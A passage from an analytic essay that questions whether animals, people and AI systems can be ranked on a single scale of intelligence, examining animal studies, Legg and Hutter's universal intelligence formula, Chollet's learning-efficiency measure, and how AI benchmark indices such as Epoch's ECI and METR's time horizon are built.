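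Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, pooled 555 correlations between animals' abilities. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of that size means that an animal that outscores another on one task will also outscore it on a second task about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

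Supporters of a general factor have replied. In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) cite a reanalysis and extension of Poirier's data that found a general factor accounting for 30% of the variance across 12 kinds of animal. They also report a factor in honeybees that accounts for 46.8% of the variance when the bees learned colours and 52.3% when they learned smells. The bee result is weak because there were only about 29 bees in the colour group and 21 in the smell group, and each bee took only three tasks. Three tasks give three correlations, and a single factor has three loadings to adjust, so it can match almost any three positive correlations exactly. In the smell group the factor was also nearly identical to simple associative learning, with a loading of 0.997. This fits quite well with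 Macphail's suspicion that forming associations was at the core of all animal problem-solving.

### Animals that beat people

A well-known case of an animal outperforming humans has not held up. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu on a memory game. Five numerals appeared on a screen, white squares replaced them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu succeeded about 80% of the time and university students about 40%. But Ayumu had practised far more, and when Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice in 2009, they matched him. The difference in practice was another contextual variable, and in this case it had made the humans look worse.

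Pigeons have a better claim to outperforming humans on a mental task. In experiments from the early 1980s, pigeons and people had to choose which of two shapes matched a sample. The other shape was a mirror image, and both could be rotated. People took longer the further the shapes were rotated, as if turning them in their heads, while pigeons were about equally quick at any angle. Similar puzzles appear in IQ tests. Five years later, the experimenters still stood by the result and could explain it only as an adaptation to how birds live. Perhaps a bird that sees the ground from every direction has little need to treat one orientation as upright. The advantage is narrow, but it counts against a ranking that puts humans ahead on everything, and against Macphail's view that humans are ordinary vertebrates with language added.

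Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Stephen Vander Wall showed in 1982 that the birds rely on remembered landmarks. When he moved the landmarks 20 centimetres, the birds searched about 20 centimetres from the seeds. He did not compare the birds with people, but few people could find so many hidden seeds months later without notes.

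### A partial order

The evidence supports a partial ranking of species. Great apes rank above most other primates on many laboratory problems, and adult humans rank above other animals on a very wide range of problems, especially those that language helps with. Below the great apes, many primates can't be confidently ranked against one another. Even the clearer rankings hold for most tasks but not all.

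Distantly related species are even harder to rank. Ravens did about as well as great apes on a set of physical and social tests, which makes it hard to rank birds below mammals. Nobody has a set of tests equally fair to a raven, a honeybee and a whale, so for many pairs of species there is no good evidence of any order.

Averaging scores would still rank every species, but the order would depend on the tests chosen. Deaner and colleagues included no social tasks, and Reader and colleagues included no measure of spatial memory. A ranking based mostly on finding food hidden six months earlier would put the nutcracker near the top.

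## Scores meant to cover every possible mind, and the problem of weights

One way to avoid choosing between tests is to use all of them. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), probably the most serious attempt at an objective scale for all minds. They took ten definitions from psychologists and reduced them to one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned that sentence into a formula that gives a number to any agent, whether a person, a bee or a program.

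In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change the guess. Mazes and chess fit the same set-up.

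The formula, added up over every environment μ in a set E, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
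- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Equal weights would be useless even for a finite set. If an agent sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the fourth, and all four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s count equally, then 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next and every strategy does equally well on average. The general version of this result is the No Free Lunch theorem.

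Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight because they think intelligent agents follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers too and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. The weights similarly favour agents that expect simple patterns. (Complexity is not the same as difficulty, since a very complex environment might pay the full reward whatever the agent does.)

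Some of the results are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that remembers which actions brought rewards after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank, and suggest that some learning programs might do better, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the maximum score.

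Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test. But a definition can be good even if nobody can apply it exactly. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to that of randomness, which is mathematically precise although no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If the formula worked, it would supply an amount of intelligence and a scale for all minds, which are steps 3 and 4 of the argument.

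### The choice of machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes can describe a maze in very few bits. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But K is an exponent in an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can multiply that weight by about a million.

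In its list of the measure's properties, *Universal Intelligence* concedes that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, though it predicts that the effect will be minor for simple machines and highly intelligent agents. The same list nevertheless describes the measure as free of "any subjective criteria".

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Hutter co-wrote eight years later (Leike and Hutter 2015), contradicts this by showing that the score is "entirely subjective". One of its proofs uses an environment in which the first action decides everything. An agent that opens with the same action as AIXI never gets any reward, and an agent that opens with any other action always gets the full reward. One can choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and cuts every other environment to a thousandth of its former weight.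 With that machine, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores at most 0.001, while an agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. The change adds only about ten bits to the description of each ordinary environment, little more than the information in one typed character.

They can also give almost any agent a score near the maximum. They use an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen strategy, and gives no reward from the first deviation onwards. With enough weight on that environment, any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like.

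The ranking of agents comes entirely from the weights given to environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads both of them to that point, then rewards one and punishes the other.

Defenders of the formula can object that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but no one has yet found a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights for the machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but no such weights exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, and vice versa, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

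A test designer can reduce the problem by choosing the questions carefully. In the C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the others, so the choice of machine matters less. This seems to work, but only because the designer has already decided to judge intelligence by letter sequences.

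Leike and Hutter's proofs show that someone has to judge which machines are sensible, and that a bad choice can have any effect. The proofs do not show that sensible machines would disagree much.

### Two agents and three kinds of environment

Even two reasonable machines can disagree. Suppose that agents A and B can expect these rewards in three kinds of environment:

| | Number patterns | Mazes | Bargaining |
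|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On the first machine, the shortest program takes 1 bit for number patterns, 2 bits for mazes and 3 bits for bargaining. (Real programs are far longer, but only the differences in length affect the ranking.) The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.0625, or about 0.59, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.075, or about 0.53, so A ranks as more intelligent.

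The second machine has a built-in command for drawing maps, so mazes take 1 bit and number patterns take 2. A scores 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.0625, or about 0.44, and B scores 0.4 + 0.125 + 0.075, or 0.60. B therefore ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. B also leads under equal weights, with an average of 0.63 to A's 0.57.

Occam's razor doesn't settle which machine is right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to the razor. The objection seems fair, because the razor is a guide to what to believe when several hypotheses fit the evidence, and that success in simple worlds matters most is a further claim. A desert ant needs to find its way home across sand. The formula weights that environment by how briefly a program can describe it, whether or not any ant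 lives there.

### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance, because developers can raise performance with training data or built-in knowledge. For example, OpenAI's program Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

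Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are how much of the information in a solution the system has before it starts training, and experience is how much relevant new information it gets during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the solution goes beyond the simplest program that would have handled the training examples. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. If the second needs 0.5, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task.

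Chollet's measure and universal intelligence can rate the same system in opposite ways. One example is a gigantic table that lists the right action for every situation in a huge range of environments. Legg and Hutter would consider it highly intelligent, since their measure does not depend on how an agent gets its results. It would score close to zero on Chollet's measure because its developers put in all the answers. Chollet compares such programs to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. The measures can also disagree, less sharply, about a child who learns quickly but knows little, since she may beat an adult on learning and lose on performance.

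Both measures capture something people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

Several things have to be settled before Chollet's formula gives a number:

- which tasks to include
- how much each task is worth, which Chollet calls subjective
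- how well a system must do to count as having solved a task
- whether the systems start with similar enough knowledge, because a full measurement of priors is impractical
- which universal machine to use, because the formula measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of programs

A system might learn from few examples but use a great deal of electricity. Chollet allows that some purposes call for measures of efficiency that include energy, time, computation or risk.

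Chollet is open about these choices. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and says that a human frame of reference is necessary, because human abilities are themselves specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet therefore recommends comparing AI systems with humans on tasks that humans can learn. That is reasonable for building human-like AI, but it gives up step 4. To compare a bat with a bee, somebody would have to choose a set of tasks that both can learn to the same standard.

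Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six candidate definitions, including ones based on IQ tests, reward and learning efficiency, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. But a bat predicts the path of a moth and a trader predicts the price of wheat, so a single score would again need weights for different kinds of prediction. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen holds that such definitions can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. A satisfactory definition could be very useful, but two such definitions could rank the same minds differently.

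### Model X and Model Y

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this problem affects every version of the linear model of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to list them, divide them into types or decide how much each type counts.

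Suppose someone builds a detailed Model X anyway. It lists the types of task, weights them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at something important, and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. The reversal of agents A and B is a small example.

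They add that human success also depends on the right surroundings. Almost all our plans would fail in interstellar space or the deep sea, and we can't detect electric fields in water. Calling a computer server stupid after leaving it in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how well we swim and echolocate. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because the evidence that their scores correlate with wider abilities comes only from people.

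Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses in patterns that people don't expect. Some image classifiers, for example, mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Critics often conclude that these systems understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. On their view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of task shows how intelligent a system is in general.

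They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of savant systems, which exceed humans in some abilities and fall well short in others. Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, contrasts such systems with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people often define as AI that matches an ordinary human in every ability. Chatbots already surpass people in some ways, so developers would have to make them worse at those things to produce an exact match. Anyone who expects AI to become just like us first may therefore not notice when it overtakes us.

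This alone doesn't refute the linear model. On a single scale, a system going from below human level to above it would have to pass through our overall level, but it could do so with a very different mixture of abilities, just as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark on a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel further claim that there is no well-defined summit, and so no three-quarter mark.

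The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he says that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, including how well they handle other people, so it has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. He concludes that no scale could rank people, machines and animals, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

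Crane may be right that intelligence has no hidden nature, but the conclusions are too strong. "Good cook" is an evaluative concept too, and some people are clearly better cooks than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Something could meet that definition even if intelligence had no scale, just as one athlete could beat another in nearly every event.

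In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, Dumouchel (2019) says that comparisons between human and artificial intelligence are "always local and partial" because they concern particular abilities, such as diagnosing cancer or recognising a cat. This described most AI systems in 2019 well. It fits less well now that one system can attempt hundreds of unrelated tasks, because a comparison across that many tasks is still partial but hardly local.

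### When the weightings agree

The best reply to the problem of weights is that we don't always need to choose one weighting. If every plausible weighting puts one mind above another, the order between them is real, though rough. One mind could be ahead of another on every dimension of intelligence, just as one box can be bigger than another in all three dimensions. This also answers the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues in an essay summarised by The New Atlantis that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

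The reply also applies to some cases where no agent dominates another. Suppose a third agent, C, is good at bargaining and little else, with expected rewards of 0.1 for number patterns, 0.1 for mazes and 0.7 for bargaining. Neither A nor B dominates C, because C is the best bargainer. But C can outscore A only if bargaining gets more than half of the total weight, and can outscore B only if bargaining gets more than four fifths. Anyone who thinks that no single kind of environment should count for more than half will therefore put C last.

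Chilson and Schwitzgebel in effect accept one such case when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their claim is about breadth, but if intelligence includes breadth, it is hard to see how a sensible weighting could put Deep Blue above an ordinary adult. The same reasoning supports ranking a chimpanzee above a frog and a program that learns from its rewards above one that acts at random.

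Weights also matter less when abilities are correlated. Suppose two testers give many people the same four tests. One counts the first two tests three times as heavily as the last two, and the other does the reverse. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the two totals correlate at 0.90, and the testers agree about the order of roughly 86% of pairs of people. If the tests do not correlate at all, the totals correlate at 0.60 and the testers agree about 70% of pairs. Because people's abilities tend to correlate, ranking people by a total works fairly well despite the arbitrary weights. This doesn't help much with minds in general, because there is no agreed population of possible minds in which to calculate the correlations.

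Many comparisons remain unsettled, such as a raven with a honeybee, or a person with a savant system that is far ahead of her at some valuable tasks and far behind at others. If the system caught up at every task where it was behind, the disagreement about weights would no longer matter to that comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen while AI systems and brains have such different designs, but their doubt is a prediction about technology and doesn't follow from their argument about weights.

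The word "plausible" is the weak point of the reply, because people decide which weightings are plausible and they tend to value what people are good at. If dolphins set the weights, echolocation might count for a lot. A defender can accept this and say, as Chollet does, that the order is relative to human interests. Such an order is good enough for choosing a tool or setting a research goal, but step 4 needs one that doesn't depend on who is judging.

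Even when two machines rank agents in the same order, the ratios between the agents' scores can differ. Both machines in the example put agent A above agent C, but A scores 3.6 times as much as C on the first and 2.7 times as much on the second.

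## How overall intelligence scores for AI systems are built

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's formula exactly, so people who say one AI system is more intelligent than another usually rely on scores built from tests, which AI researchers call benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a 2025 score by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues each combine many results into one number. The evaluation group METR instead measures what a model can do by how many hours the same work takes humans.

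### Nine tests and a weighted average

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and publishes comparisons. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, is a weighted average of results on nine tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with thousands of files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating 1,812 |
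| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a project to accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research through typed commands | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
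| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with marks for not inventing answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 65.

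The model with the highest overall score is not the best on every test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 46 overall but did best on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A new model can also do worse than the one it replaces on some tests. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which used an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse on a set of tasks from 44 occupations.

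A test's effect on the overall score depends on how its results are scaled as well as on its published weight. AA-Briefcase rates models using Elo, a system borrowed from chess in which ratings depend on who beats whom. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, partly by how professional it looks. Artificial Analysis turns the rating into a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Sonnet 5.5's 1,812 becomes 65.6%. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the effect of every rating point, although the official weight would still be 15%.

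Test design also sets the zero point. The physics test began with 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models always solved. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, so Astra got 1.6 times as many right. If both models also solved the 30 dropped problems, they would score 84% and 69% on all 70, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point range is nearly twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for about an eighth of what Opus 5.5 cost, so someone who capped spending per task would rank it above Opus 5.5. People also do better with more time, but an IQ test gives everyone the same time limit.

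The index changes quickly because models outgrow the tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve. Such changes help to tell models apart, but they prevent direct comparison of scores over time. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured. After two revisions that month, the same model scored 53. In November the best model scored 65, so anyone who compared only the top scores would conclude that the best AI had become slightly less intelligent since September. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes a gallery of AI models, warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

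The gaps between models are no more stable than the scores. Artificial Analysis puts the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, at three points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released it for download. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. So the index is not an interval scale of intelligence, although its points are valid units for marks on nine tests. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which it says uses a statistical method called item response theory.

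### One curve for every test

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 AI models with this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

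C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ turns any number into a percentage, giving 50% when C equals D. This is the Rasch model with a slope, α, added for each benchmark. A computer tries many values of C, D and α and keeps those that best match the known scores.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the equation predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. With a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, it predicts 1% and 6%, so the same difference in capability looks large on the first test and small on the second. Because the equation accounts for difficulty, Epoch can compare models released years apart, even if the older one fails every hard test and the newer one gets top marks on every easy one.

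The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The benchmarks include maths, coding, chess puzzles and fiction. A statistical method sets their weights, giving more influence to those that carry the most information. People still choose the benchmarks, and Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

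If the equation is right, capability is on an interval scale. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve the slopes. Epoch uses this freedom to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It likens the index to an IQ test, calls the absolute values meaningless, and says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

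But the equal steps come from the shape of the curve. We could stretch the scale so that each step counted for more than the one before, then bend the curve to compensate, and the predicted scores would be identical. Michell raised the same difficulty about the Rasch model. AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to address it, because they can ask one model the same question hundreds of times and see how often it succeeds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that this makes the cancellation conditions testable for AI, with caveats such as sampling error and the possibility that a test draws on several abilities. An index that met these conditions would have a better claim than IQ to be an interval scale.

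The equation also predicts that the model with the higher C will score higher on every benchmark, but real models don't behave this way. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture capability, and say they chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would be informative.

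Small leads on such an index mean little. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Fable 5.1 also led Astra on the Artificial Analysis index on 4 September 2026. Five days later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced tests that made up 15% of the index, the two were tied at 53.

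Adding humans makes the problem worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to put people and models on one scale. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. No single C can produce both results, so the post uses four separate scales for skill. This is a problem for step 4, which needs people and machines on a single scale.

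### Ten abilities borrowed from people

Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach and started with humans. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. Their score uses ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
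- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities gets a score from 0 to 100%, and the overall score is their unweighted average. A score of 100% would mean the system had reached the standard of a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%.

This is the clearest of the three scores because it has a stated target. But its list of abilities comes from studies of how people differ, and people who are good at one ability tend to be good at the others, so an average hides relatively little. GPT-5's scores varied widely, with 60% for auditory processing, 40% for visual processing and 0% for storing long-term memories. A person who couldn't store memories would have severe amnesia, and it would be misleading to describe them as 58% of the way to a well-educated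 adult.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for a total lack of another. To see how much this matters, suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities, and another scores 60 on all three:

| | Scores 90, 90, 10 | Scores 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 |
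| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. The harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and takes the reciprocal of that average. The uneven system ranks higher under the arithmetic mean but lower under the other two.

The right average depends on the work. Suppose the scores are chances of success. If every task needs only one of the three abilities, and each is needed equally often, the uneven system completes 63.3% of the tasks and the even one completes 60%, so the arithmetic mean is correct. If every task needs all three abilities, the uneven system succeeds about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and the even one about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the geometric mean puts them in the right order. Most real work is a mixture, and the proportions differ from job to job.

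Fourati avoids choosing one average by using a whole family of them:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for the scores on the separate abilities. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. In the example, the even system scores higher than the uneven one when p is below about 0.8. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. GPT-5's score is therefore about twice GPT-4's on one measure and more than three times GPT-4's on the other, and neither ratio measures how many times more intelligent it is.

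Fourati is right that abilities can be bottlenecks, since someone with a poor working memory will struggle to reason through a long argument. But a forgetful person can compensate by carrying a notebook, and an AI system can do so by saving files. Fourati supports the new measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on a hard set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't comparable, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched 58% just as well.

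The measure is also very sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with one hundredth would give about 40%. In practice, a system with a millionth of a human's ability to store memories hardly differs from one with a hundredth, and a designer has no obvious way to choose between the two replacement values.

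### Hours of human work

METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

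Hours form a ratio scale, so a 20-hour horizon is twice as long as a 10-hour one. But a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent. Similarly, a high jumper who clears two metres is not twice as athletic as one who clears one, even though height is also on a ratio scale.

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR chooses, and these are mostly software tasks. A computer can instantly multiply hundred-digit numbers, which would take a person hours by hand, so a very simple program would have a horizon of many hours on a set of long multiplications. Nobody would call that program highly intelligent, because it can't do anything else. METR's tasks are much more varied and useful, but the horizon still mainly measures performance on software work, at a 50% success rate that would be unacceptable in many jobs.

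Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their conversion formula gives the horizon in minutes as

e^(3.69C − 4.58)

With GPT-4's capability of 1.60, this comes to about four minutes, and with GPT-5's 2.65 it comes to about three hours. The best models' capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, which is steady progress on the capability scale but a 7.6-fold increase every year when measured in hours. The same models can therefore appear to be improving steadily or explosively, depending on the unit.

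### Ceilings and floors

Averages can also hide how reliably a system succeeds. Suppose system X always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, while system Y has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Both average 90%. But if each question is asked five times, X answers 90% of the questions correctly all five times, while Y does so for only about 59%.

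A system's floor is the share of questions it gets right every time, and its ceiling is the share it gets right at least once. X's ceiling is 90% too, while Y's is nearly 100%.

When a model has run a benchmark at several settings, Epoch uses the highest score for ECI because it wants to capture the upper end of what each model can do. That is reasonable for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, but someone who wants an assistant to read medical charts will care more about a model's worst performance. These two people could rank the same two models in opposite orders even if they agreed on every test result.

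Some newer models did worse than older ones on SuperARC, a test that Hector Zenil and colleagues built on a principle similar to the one behind Legg and Hutter's weights. Models have to continue sequences and find short programs that would generate them. The test is narrow, and the newer models could easily have done worse because developers had trained them for other work, such as writing software. Still, if each new release simply had more of one general capacity, we would not expect newer models to be worse at finding patterns.

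### An index that only has to be useful

Most builders of these scores don't claim to have found the quantity that step 3 needs. Artificial Analysis accepts that its index has limitations and may not suit every purpose, but calls it "a more useful synthesis" for comparing language models than any other existing metric. Ho and colleagues defend their single number by pointing out that its rankings broadly match what people find when they use the models. Van der Maas and colleagues take a similar view of IQ, which they treat as an index like the Dow Jones average.

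It is a good defence for many purposes. Someone who has to pick a model from a list of 264 can't study the results of 59 benchmarks for each. Broad conclusions can also hold when the index changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's capabilities, scored models with ECI and then tried the Artificial Analysis index on the 55% of papers where this was possible. Two of its main results kept the same direction.

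However, a score is useful only for the purposes for which someone has checked it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high score may identify the best model available without showing that it is good enough for a particular job.

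Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" when evaluating AI systems and measure generality instead, meaning how well a system performs across many tasks. They found that models that do well on Chollet's ARC puzzles are not reliably the ones people prefer or the best at tasks such as extracting names from a text. They argue that an engineer can build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without assuming that one athletic intelligence underlies all three.

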